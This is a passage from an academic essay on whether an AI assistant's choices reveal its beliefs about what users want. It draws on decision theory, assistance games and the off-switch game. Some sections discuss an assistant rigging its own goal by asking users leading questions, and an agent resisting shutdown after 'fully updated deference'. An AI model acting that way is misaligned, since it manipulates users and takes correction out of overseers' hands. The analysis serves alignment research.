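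Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that these axioms are not enough to separate the prior from the utilities. If we replace Savage's p with any other distribution q that gives every state some probability, and multiply the utility u in each state s by p(s)/q(s), the agent's preferences don't change, so they still satisfy every axiom. This is the rescaling from the papers example, with states in place of objectives. For example, if an agent is always indifferent between betting on an event and betting against it, Savage's method gives the event a probability of 1/2. A probability of 1/3 fits just as well if utilities are multiplied by 3/2 when the event happens and by 3/4 when it doesn't.

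The uniqueness clause holds only among representations that give each consequence the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* notes that the axioms do not imply this condition, and calls it "devoid of behavioral content". Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, traces part of the confusion to two similar phrases. State-independent preferences, which P3 and P4 describe and which choices can refute, guarantee that a representation with a single utility function exists. State-independent utility is the further claim, which choices cannot test, that this representation is the correct one.

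Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s proposed measuring beliefs through bets, began with an "ethically neutral" event, one the agent does not care about in itself. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away, because the agent's choices cannot show that an event is neutral in the required sense.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1992), in *Small Worlds and State Dependent Utilities*, trace the problem to the choice of which outcomes to treat as constant. An example from their 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities, retold by Baccelli, involves two currencies. Suppose that a euro is worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent between a dollar payable if the event happens and a dollar payable if it doesn't. An analyst who treats the dollar as constant infers that the event has a probability of 1/2. But the same trader is also indifferent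 between two euros payable if the event happens and one euro payable if it doesn't, so an analyst who treats the euro as constant infers a probability of 1/3. Both analysts have applied Savage's method correctly to the same preferences. In the papers example, the interruption was the outcome treated as constant, like the dollar here.

### What bets reveal and what they miss

Savage knew about the problem. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, he called it serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The letters discuss a Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) has Mr. Smith bet on the result and works through several ways her death might change what money is worth to him. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x.

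Without her, Mr. Smith might become more cautious, so that the utility of x dollars would be √x. The event he prefers to bet on would then depend on the size of the prize, which violates P4. Or he might renounce worldly goods and prefer less money to more, which violates P3. In both cases an observer can see from the bets that something is wrong with Savage's method.

But suppose that Mr. Smith would merely enjoy everything half as much if she died, so that the utility would be x/2. This violates no axiom. If he believes the operation has an even chance of success, the weight on money is 1/2 if she lives and 1/4 if she dies, so an observer using Savage's method will report a probability of 2/3 that she lives. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the observer will report that her death is impossible.

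Bets can therefore reveal a change in the direction or shape of a utility function, but not in its overall scale. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) concludes that an observer could assign the same uniform prior to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently those agents behave. He also concludes that choices do not even settle which states have zero probability, because an agent who thinks a state impossible behaves like one who is indifferent to everything that happens in it. An assistant that never takes any precaution in case the user wants the papers kept may give θ2 zero probability, or it may be indifferent to everything that happens to such a user. If possible losses under θ2 do affect its choices, however, we can infer that it gives θ2 some probability.

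Behavior reveals more about utilities than about beliefs. Rescaling a state multiplies all the utility differences within it by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. In every version of the papers example, wrongly discarding the papers is six times as bad as asking an unneeded question, when both are compared with leaving them. Baccelli observes that most decision theorists require no more than this of a measure of utility. In principle, then, an assistant's choices could reveal a good deal about how it would serve each kind of user, but almost nothing about how probable it considers each kind.

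Paying someone to state their beliefs accurately has the same problem. Tsakas considers a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is equally valuable to her either way, her probability that he recovers must be 0.9. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the probability is 9/11, or about 0.82. Suppose a researcher asks her for this probability and pays her by the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts an amount proportional to the square of her error. This rule rewards honesty in someone who cares only about the average payment. But in the second case her best answer is still 0.9, the same wrong number we would infer from her insurance decision, because choosing a report under a scoring rule amounts to choosing a bet.

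### Does it matter if the weights are not beliefs?

One response is to choose a prior for its usefulness and stop asking whether the agent believes it. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) take this approach in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. They weaken P4 so that attitudes to risk may differ between a few broad events, such as being alive and being dead in a life-insurance problem. Expected utility can still represent the agent's preferences, but the prior is no longer unique. They note that if two such priors for the same agent are updated by Bayes' rule, the posteriors differ but lead to the same preferences, as happened with the grumble about the papers.

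Karni and Schmeidler then propose a convention of scaling the utilities so that a small gain from the agent's present wealth is worth the same in every state. A classic theorem by Kenneth Arrow says that a risk-averse investor buys at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. The theorem holds for the probabilities this convention produces, even when it fails for the investor's actual beliefs. Suppose an investor thinks two states are equally likely but values a dollar twice as much in the first. The convention assigns that state a probability of 2/3. An asset that gains $1 in the first state and loses $1.50 in the second loses 25 cents on average according to the investor's beliefs, but gains about 17 cents according to the conventional probabilities, and the investor buys at least a little of it. Karni and Schmeidler do not claim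 to have found the investor's beliefs, and they point out that the conventional probabilities can change when the investor's wealth does.

The statistician Herman Rubin went further in 1987, holding that a coherent agent can be fully Bayesian without any separation of prior from utility. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) explains that Rubin wanted axioms as weak as possible, in the hope of finding a consistent alternative to Bayesian behavior. His axioms concern which options an agent would pick from each set on offer. They yield a separate utility function for each state and, with a version of Savage's "sure-thing" principle, an overall utility that is a weighted sum of the separate ones. The agent therefore still behaves like a Bayesian, but the weights need not be probabilities, since each is the product of a probability, if there is one, and an arbitrary scale factor. Rubin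 did not consider this a failure of rationality.

Rubin's attitude seems right to me for predicting what the agent will do with the same kinds of outcomes, because the arithmetic gives the same forecasts for every version.

Tsakas likewise sees no harm in assuming state-independent utility when the aim is only to predict the woman's insurance purchases. The assumption becomes a problem when someone wants to use the inferred belief for another purpose, such as predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer. A developer faces the same problem when trying to infer the probability an assistant assigns to users wanting their files deleted, in order to combine it with the developer's own view of the harm.

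Some safety questions depend only on the weight. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the human's best hint worked only on a robot with a prior of at least 1/3 on shape A. That threshold assumes that failing the human is equally bad whichever shape they want. Suppose a robot's utilities instead made failing the human 8/3 times as bad when they want A. Then a prior of only 0.2 would make the robot as easy to steer as a prior of 0.4 would with equal stakes. Predicting whether the hint will work therefore doesn't require separating the prior from the stakes.

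### Baccelli's reappraisal

In the 2019 paper, Baccelli describes two common, pessimistic views among decision theorists about this problem. Robert Nau has defended the view that it affects every theory that tries to infer beliefs from choices among payoffs, whether or not the theory uses expected utility. He concludes that beliefs must be taken as basic and learned from what people report. Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini have defended the view that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only if the agent has some influence over which state occurs.

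Baccelli rejects both views by looking more closely at why rescaling works. With a single prior, one scale factor per state works for every act. If the probabilities vary from act to act, the factors needed to compensate for a change in them will usually vary too, so the utility of a payoff would have to depend on the act that produced it as well as on the state. If the observer rules out that odd dependence, some alternative priors are eliminated, and all of them are if the agent's choices involve at least as many linearly independent distributions as there are states.

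An agent who can influence the state has probabilities that vary in this way. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility, a rule that uses a set of priors and judges each act by the prior least favorable to it, also has such probabilities, even if it has no influence over the state. The problem is less severe outside expected utility than within it.

This helps only a little, as Baccelli acknowledges. It assumes that utilities do not depend on the act, which choices cannot confirm. A set of priors inferred from choices may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs. The problem also remains unsolvable under the same assumptions for ordinary expected utility, which uses a single prior.

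A Bayes-optimal assistant belongs to this last group. An observer could avoid the problem by modeling the network as a maxmin agent, but would then have to identify a set of priors rather than a single one. Methods that rely on the agent influencing the state don't help much either, because assistance games normally fix θ before the assistant acts. An assistant that could change what its user wants would fall outside that model and raise separate concerns.

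### When the unknown state is what someone wants

State-independent utility is a natural starting assumption when the state is tomorrow's weather and the prize is ten dollars, but not when the states are possible human goals, because those states differ in what is valuable. Discarding the papers is the best action under θ1 and the worst under θ2. If the observer describes the outcomes physically, as papers gone or papers kept, the assistant's preferences violate P3, as the unworldly Mr. Smith's do.

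The observer could make P3 hold by describing outcomes by how satisfied the user is, since a fully satisfied user would then count as the same outcome under either objective. But this description requires assuming the comparison of scales that the observer was looking for, namely that satisfying a user who wants the papers gone is exactly as valuable as satisfying one who wants them kept. That assumption was not part of the original payoffs, where the gap between the best and worst actions was 4 under θ1 and 6 under θ2.

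An observer could not separate the prior from the utilities even by knowing how each kind of user would choose among all possible gambles. A user with objective θ2 would, for example, be indifferent between a certain interruption and a one-in-six chance of losing the papers. Choices like this fix the proportions within each column of payoffs, but not its zero or its unit. No user's choices show how the two columns compare, because each user has only one of the two objectives.

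According to Wechsler, Rubin weakened the axioms partly because moving from a known state to an unknown one is formally the same as moving from one decision-maker to a group. If we have no general way to compare different people's utility scales, we also have no general way to split the weights into a prior and utilities. Rubin meant this as an analogy, but an assistant can actually be uncertain about which person it is serving, or what that person wants.

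The geometric proof of the complete class theorem has the same ambiguity, because the geometry does not determine whether a large weight on an objective means that the objective is probable or important. When Che and colleagues attach the weights from such a proof to people, the weights express how much each person's welfare counts.

Even a complete record of training may not separate the prior from the utilities. Suppose a developer trains one assistant on twice as many cottage goals as tower goals, with equal rewards, and another on equal numbers of each, with double rewards for cottages. Average reward ranks policies identically in the two cases, so perfect training would produce the same behavior. But someone who took the prior to be the frequency of goals in training would report 2/3 for cottages in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A common utility scale for different goals is therefore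 a convention unless something beyond the assistant's choices fixes it, such as a justified assumption about which outcomes are equally bad for every user.

### The same problem between moral theories

Philosophers face a closely related problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. A popular proposal is to multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) points out that this total depends on how value compares across theories, and that what makes such comparisons true needs to be explained. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) has a chapter on these comparisons.

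Riedener (2015) builds on results about state-dependent utility, with a moral theory in the role of the state. In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2020) assumes that each theory's ranking of the options satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the overall ranking in light of one's uncertainty does too. A Pareto condition ties the overall ranking to the rankings of the separate theories. Given these assumptions, the overall ranking has an expected-utility representation that is unique in the relevant respects, and Riedener uses it to explain what comparisons between theories mean.

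A person in this position has an advantage over someone observing a network, because they can usually say how much credence they give each theory. Suppose they give one theory a credence of 0.2 and another 0.8, but their overall ranking weights the two equally. Then a unit of value on the first theory must count for four times as much as a unit on the second. The observer of a network has only the overall ranking, so they can't make this comparison by dividing the weights by the credences.

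Another approach is to impose a common scale by rule. Variance voting, to which MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter, adjusts the theories so that their values have the same variance across the options. Applied to the three options for the papers, with equal weight on each, this rule gives a prior of about 0.60 from the assistant's behavior. A simpler rule, which Karni and Schmeidler mention as another way to choose a unique prior, sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 under each objective. It gives about 0.61. Both rules are sensitive to options that the assistant would never take. If it could also shred the papers, with payoffs of 4 and −8, the figures would fall to about 0.53 and 0.54, although its behavior and its evidence would not change.

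Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a more serious objection to variance normalization and other methods that avoid comparing theories directly. In some sequences of choices, these methods recommend a course of action that is worse, in expected moral value, according to every theory the person gives any credence. The Nash bargaining rule showed a similar defect when applied to two sets of options.

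In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) takes the more modest position that some moral theories share enough principles to be compared precisely, even if very different theories do not, and that the hard cases are no reason to give up on comparison. Goals can overlap in the same way. Users who disagree about the papers may well agree about nearly everything else, including how annoying interruptions are, which then provides a plausible common unit. It is harder to find one for a user who wants a quick answer and a user who wants to be talked out of a decision, because the second may welcome questions that annoy the first.

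## Does asking or deferring show that a network is uncertain about the goal?

Even if behavior can't reveal the probability a network assigns to each goal, it might still show that the network is uncertain about the goal. Asking a question or waiting for approval looks like good evidence of uncertainty, because a system already certain of its user's goal would seem to have no reason to do either.

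### Uncertainty compared with a fixed compromise

Suppose two assistants face the pile of papers. One is uncertain between θ1 and θ2, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The other is certain of a single goal, the weighted average of the two, so it values discarding the papers at 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 and leaving them at 0. If neither can learn anything about the user, both discard the papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as well known that, in standard models of sequential choice, replacing a distribution over reward functions with its average does not change an agent's behavior if the agent can never learn more about the reward.

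The two assistants differ once the user can answer a question. The uncertain one will follow the answer, so asking is worth 1.8 after subtracting the interruption. The one with the compromise goal will discard the papers whatever the user says, so asking is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and it would gain nothing from an answer even without the interruption. It also ignores hints. If the user stays silent about the mess, the uncertain assistant's posterior on θ1 falls to 0.25 and it no longer discards the papers, but the other assistant still does.

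An assistant that accepts a loss to ask and then acts on the answer therefore can't have this compromise as its goal. The same reasoning rules out any other goal that assigns a fixed value to getting rid of the papers, because under such a goal, learning what the user wants could never change the best action.

A network can also ask questions because it is uncertain about facts rather than the goal. An assistant might know that the user wants to keep tax records and throw out everything else, and ask only because it can't tell whether these papers are tax records. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color but is unsure which color that is. Its questions about color would not show that it had any doubt about making paperclips.

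### A fixed goal of obeying

An assistant whose only goal is to do what the user says, and which is unsure only about what the user will say, would also ask about the papers. Users in this example answer truthfully, so they say they want the papers gone exactly when they do. The payoffs of 4 and −6 could therefore depend on what the user wants or on what the user says, and the assistant would make the same choices either way.

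*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. A human gives a robot orders, and the robot uses them to infer θ and takes the action that looks best. The optimal robot of this kind follows every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning they always order the best action. Watching a robot obey perfect orders will therefore never show whether it is trying to obey or trying to serve the human's goal.

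Orders that may be mistaken can distinguish an assistant that is uncertain about the goal from one that simply obeys. Suppose one answer in ten is a slip of the tongue. Hearing "clear them away" then multiplies the odds on θ1 by 9. Discarding the papers is better than leaving them when these odds are above 3/2, so an uncertain assistant should discard them only if its prior odds were above 1/6 (a probability of 1/7). If it has just watched the user retrieve the same pile from the bin twice, its prior odds may well be lower, and it would then leave the papers or check again, whereas an assistant that simply obeys would throw them out.

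Another useful test is to give the network an order that makes no sense under any candidate goal. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a goal is a pair of weights on the two features. Apart from exact ties, no pair of weights makes the middle action best, so a robot that infers goals will not carry out an order to take it. The observer has to know every feature, though, because an additional feature could make the order reasonable.

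Disobeying mistaken orders still doesn't show that a robot has a prior. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that never holds a distribution over goals. It adopts the θ under which the orders so far are most probable, a maximum likelihood estimate that needs no prior. They prove that this robot follows the human's first order whenever any goal-inferring robot would. In the simulations, it then obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

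### A taste for asking

If human raters reward questions, training could produce an assistant that values asking for its own sake. The simplest way to check for this is to see what the assistant does with the answer. An assistant with the compromise goal and a bonus of more than 1 for asking would ask about the papers, then discard them even if the user wanted them kept.

If the assistant does heed the user's answer, an observer can vary how much that answer is worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did this with two versions of their question-answering task. In one, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, the user could correct it. A correction provides much the same information as an answer to a question, so asking in advance is less valuable when the user can correct the assistant later. In the papers example, suppose the user can fish the papers out of the bin at a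 loss of r. Discarding them first is then worth 2.8 − 0.3r, which is better than asking if r is below 10/3.

With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, only the researchers' own Bayesian assistant adapted in this way. When the user could make corrections, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, while every other method asked more questions. One of those methods also kept explicit probabilities for the user's possible intents, but it chose questions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve what it did next. An assistant can therefore fail this test even when it is uncertain about what the user wants.

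How often ordinary language models ask questions is only weakly related to how uncertain they are. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to find it among 24. They separately asked each model how likely each piece was to be the right one. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 requested clarification on 3.5 percent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. All three asked more often when their stated probabilities were more spread out, but the correlations were only between 0.18 and 0.39. The stated probabilities were also an imperfect guide to the models' errors, since adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent but hardly changed the stated uncertainty. The models often became confident in the wrong piece.

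Not asking is also weak evidence of certainty. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often recognized 60 to 80 percent of ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous. When the models just had to answer, even those that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so the recognition rates partly reflect a general tendency to call questions ambiguous.

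Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, which would act like a high penalty for interrupting in the papers example. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models to request clarification whenever they were uncertain, and the models still often failed to turn their uncertainty into suitable questions.

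### Goals that depend on the answer

The most stubborn rival to uncertainty about the goal is a goal whose content depends on what the user says. For any message h, define

W(a,h) = Σ P(θ|h) U(a,θ), summed over every θ.

An assistant with utility W is certain of its goal, which simply says that discarding the papers is worth 2.75 after a grumble and −3.5 after silence. It is uncertain only about whether the user will grumble. For any policy π that picks an action after each message,

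Σ P(h) W(π(h),h) = Σ p(θ) P(h|θ) U(π(h),θ),

where the left side sums over messages and the right side over messages and objectives. Both assistants therefore rank every policy in the same order. If h also records which questions the assistant asked, the result covers conversations that the assistant helped to steer. No set of choices can separate the two, so a test for beliefs has to ban utilities that depend on the evidence.

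Observers can test a narrower version, in which the goal depends on the answer but not on how the assistant got it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, the child just learns which goal they would both name. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", then the choice of whom to ask determines the goal, and a child who wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can shift, on average, the goal it ends up with.

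In the papers example, suppose the assistant can ask either a neutral question or a leading one, such as "Shall I get rid of all this clutter for you?", and that every user says yes to the leading one. Asking either question lowers utility by 1.

| Option | Uncertain between θ1 and θ2 | Certain of the compromise | Goal set by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask the neutral question | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
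| Ask the leading question | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Without an answer, the third assistant uses the average of the two goals. The leading question is useless to an assistant trying to learn the user's goal, because the answer contains no information. It is the best option for an assistant whose goal is whatever the user agrees to. Under the original payoffs, asking the leading question and then discarding the papers is worth 3 under θ1 and −7 under θ2, less in both cases than discarding them at once. That policy is dominated, so no prior over the two objectives can explain it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that a riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward with certainty under every goal it is considering.

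This test works only if the assistant has some influence over the answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process isn't riggable, and the set of possible environments is large enough, the process is equivalent in expectation to learning about a goal that the environment has already fixed. An observer who can add possible worlds can then describe the assistant either way.

### Deference before and after learning

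An assistant that defers in order to learn should defer less as it learns more. In the off-switch game with a rational human, the advantage of waiting for approval is the expected loss the human would prevent or the expected gain the human would allow, whichever is smaller. For the papers, the expected loss is smaller, so the advantage before any hint is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. One grumble reduces it to 0.75, and a second, equally informative grumble reduces it to about 0.27.

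If the human makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting can become negative. Suppose waiting carries no penalty but the user gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, and let p be the assistant's current probability for θ1. Compared with discarding the papers at once, waiting gains 0.9 × 6 × (1 − p) by saving papers the user wants and loses 0.1 × 4 × p by saving papers the user doesn't want. Waiting is better only while p is below about 0.93. One grumble raises p to 0.875, and the assistant still prefers to wait. A second raises p to about 0.95, and the assistant then prefers to act without approval.

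Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this point in his discussion of "fully updated deference." According to Astral Codex Ten, his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. An agent that has learned everything it can about its goal has no further reason to defer. If it is still uncertain, it acts on the weighted average of the possible goals, exactly like the assistant with the compromise goal. An agent that foresees this may also resist being switched off now, if it expects its later, better-informed self to serve the goal better than people would without it.

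Defenders of assistance games can reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's estimate converges on the true θ, it eventually disobeys only suboptimal orders. But their proof requires the true θ to be on the robot's list of possible objectives. When they left out features the human cared about, the robot became less obedient than it should have been. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone can write down a list that includes what people want, and a model of human behavior good enough to identify it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* doesn't settle this, because it analyzes a single exchange and leaves repeated ones to future work.

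Behavior at one moment is a poor guide to whether a network is uncertain about the goal. An assistant that discards the papers without asking may have learned that the user wants them gone, or it may have been certain from the start. It may also still assign θ1 a probability of 0.7 but have nobody left to ask. An assistant that defers in early tests may stop deferring after a month with the same user.

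How deference changes as the network learns is more informative. If uncertainty about the goal explains the deference, it should fall faster when the user's remarks reveal more about the goal, and return when a new user arrives. A network that simply prefers to ask, or that has a fixed goal of obeying, should show neither change. But the maximum likelihood robot and an assistant with utility W would both show these changes too.

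How much an assistant defers also depends on its model of the human. In the block-building game, a human who wanted shape A couldn't correct a robot whose prior on A was too low. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human can convey either shape, whatever the robot's prior, if the robot interprets the human's moves as deliberate signals. Two robots can therefore be equally uncertain about the goal but differ greatly in how readily they accept correction.

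### Doubt about the goal or shares in a decision

The weights on θ1 and θ2 can also be read as two people's shares in a decision, with no uncertainty about goals. Suppose the objectives belong to two people who share the office, and everybody knows what each of them wants. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi for sequences of decisions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if it is admissible with people in place of objectives. By the theorem, if the two people agree about the facts, any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed sum of their utilities, weighted by their shares. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, discarding the papers is worth 1, so the result is again the fixed compromise, and there is no reason to ask whose goal is the right one.

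Fixed shares can't explain an assistant whose weights change with the evidence. But Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that shares must also change if the people have different beliefs. After an observation o, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

Σ w(j) P(o|j) V(a,j,o), summed over the people j,

where w(j) is person j's initial share, P(o|j) is the probability that person j gave to o, and V(a,j,o) is the utility that person j would expect from action a after seeing o. The shares therefore change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, and people whose predictions were better gain influence.

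In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. If the shares start equal, a red cake moves them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice everything. No fixed shares can give both people an expected 27. Any initial share for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same policy.

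Critch and Russell also prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two people exactly when it is optimal for a single agent that is unsure which of the two has the right beliefs and utilities. The papers example can therefore be retold without any doubt about goals. One owner of the office wants the papers gone and thinks the next visitor will grumble with probability 0.9, while the other wants them kept and puts the probability at 0.3. If the visitor grumbles, the first owner's share rises from 0.7 to 0.875, just as the posterior did. In this version, asking a question settles a bet between owners who each feel sure of the answer.

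The case for interpreting the weights on goals as uncertainty is strongest when an assistant serves one person. There is then a fact about what that person wants, and their words are evidence about it. The likelihoods describe how people with different wishes talk, which researchers can check. Interpreting the weights as different owners' shares would require two owners who happen to disagree about grumbling in just the right way to produce the same behavior. When the goals do belong to different people, Critch concedes that the hidden variable representing whose outlook is correct is a fiction, because it ties how the world works to which goal the machine ought to pursue.

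The case for reading the weights as shares is strongest when an assistant serves a group, such as the office software jointly controlled by a team that Critch and Russell mention. The members may know exactly what they want, in which case the weights don't measure uncertainty about goals. The initial weights can come from a negotiation, and the later changes follow from Pareto optimality, since members who refused them would be turning down a bet that each expects to win. Critch adds that if a person behaved this way, the shift in weights might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question. A sense of having been in doubt would then fit either reading.

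A chatbot trained on many people's ratings could fit both descriptions. A weight of 0.7 might reflect how likely the current user is to want the papers gone, or how much the raters who wanted such papers gone counted in training. The difference matters when a weight falls close to zero. If the weights are probabilities, almost certainly nobody wants the papers kept, and ignoring θ2 does no harm. If they are shares, somebody still wants the papers kept but has lost influence over the policy because they predicted badly. The policy is the same in both cases, so we would have to find out whom the assistant serves and where its weights came from to tell which is true.

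## What if the network does not choose optimally?

So far, the observer has assumed that the assistant updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real networks make mistakes, and some of these are systematic. An observer who assumes the wrong decision rule can infer the wrong prior even if the payoffs and likelihoods are correct.

With the original payoffs, the assistant that discards the papers after a grumble and leaves them alone after silence had to have a prior on θ1 between 0.625 and 0.7. But suppose it overreacts by counting each grumble or silence twice. A grumble then multiplies the odds on θ1 by 9 instead of 3, and silence divides them by 49 instead of 7. The same two choices now fit any prior from about 0.36 to 0.94.

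An assistant can also underreact to evidence. If it gave the user's reactions their proper weight, no prior could explain a policy of always asking, whether or not the user grumbles. But if it gives each reaction half its proper weight, so that a grumble multiplies the odds by √3 and silence divides them by √7, always asking is consistent with any prior from about 0.47 to 0.74.

Habits cause a similar problem. An optimal assistant with a prior of 0.7 switches from asking to discarding the papers when the cost of an interruption reaches 1.8. An assistant with a prior of 0.8 switches at the same point if it asks by default and discards only when discarding is better by at least 0.6. The observer could treat this 0.6 as a flaw in how the assistant chooses or as extra value it places on asking, and would predict the same switch either way.

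### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) studies this division in general. The paper is about inferring human rewards, where a machine observes a person and tries to work out what they want so that it can help them. Much of the mathematics applies to anything with a policy, including a network.

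They describe an agent by a reward function, which plays the part of the utilities, and a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy. To separate the problem from a shortage of data, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so further observation would add no information.

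For any policy π, at least three pairs are compatible:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

The first planner is rational, the second anti-rational and the third indifferent. Reversing the signs of both the payoffs and the planner also leaves behavior unchanged for less artificial pairs. Suppose we negate every payoff in the papers example and have the assistant pick the action with the lowest expected utility. Before any hint, discarding is then worth −1, asking −1.8 and leaving 0. The assistant still asks, although asking is now the worst of the three actions.

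Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to draw a practical consequence for a helper that doesn't know the reward. Whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

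The ambiguity is therefore much larger than what comes from trading probability against stakes. If only the utility scales were unknown, an observer could still rule out four of the nine policies for the papers. An indifferent planner is compatible with all nine, and because its choices don't depend on probabilities, it is also compatible with every prior, even one that gives θ2 zero probability.

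### Does simplicity pick out the right split?

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest description that fits the behavior favors these contrived-looking pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

The shortest program that produces any compatible pair needs only one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For example, the indifferent planner just returns the policy it was given, and its reward is zero. In a reasonable programming language, these additions take at most some small number of bits, c, so the complexity of each contrived pair is within c bits of that of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward is also a short operation,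 so a sensible pair and its negative have nearly the same complexity.

The other half of the argument is that the sensible description of a person is much longer than this minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence about people. In one experiment on the anchoring effect, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such bias. They add that judgments about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even for one person when the questions come in a different order. Also, despite a very long search, no one has found a simple procedure for inferring a person's values from their behavior.

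But a complicated description may still be the shortest one. Any program that reproduces a person's behavior has to reproduce their biases too. Suppose the shortest such program computes what the person wants and then applies the person's flawed way of planning. The contrived pairs would then contain this program plus something extra, so the sensible pair would be slightly shorter. A slight advantage can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a description's weight for every extra bit. Ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

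A better defense of the conjecture than the intricacy of human biases is that a sensible pair specifies which behaviors are mistakes, and the policy does not. We can work out from the policy how much someone would pay for chocolate after thinking of a high number, but not whether they are wrong to pay it. If there were a simple way to compute which behaviors are mistakes from the policy, the sensible pair would be barely more complex than the policy. People have long failed to find one, which is some evidence that it doesn't exist, though far from proof.

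Another reply, which I find less convincing, is that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and someone could always put the whole history into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing, yet scientists still trust simplicity. But much of what physicists want is prediction, and every split that yields the same history predicts it equally well. In Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, the observer can already predict everything the agent will do and wants the split for its own sake.

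The reversed signs are the hardest part to answer. A statistician who minimizes a loss makes the same choices as an economist who maximizes the negative of that loss, and which convention gives the shorter program depends on the programming language. The choice of convention makes no difference as long as the planner and the reward stay together, but it becomes dangerous if someone extracts the reward alone and gives it to another system to maximize.

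The proofs don't assume that the agent is human, so for a network the list of compatible pairs is the same and the contrived pairs are still close to the minimum complexity. The evidence for the conjecture comes from psychology and anthropology, so it doesn't carry over. A small network trained on a clean task might have a short and sensible description in terms of a prior, utilities and a planner. But the shortest description of a large chatbot's policy may well be its architecture, training data and training procedure, none of which is a prior over users' goals. The simplest description would then not separate into a prior, utilities and a planner. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that can't come from observation.

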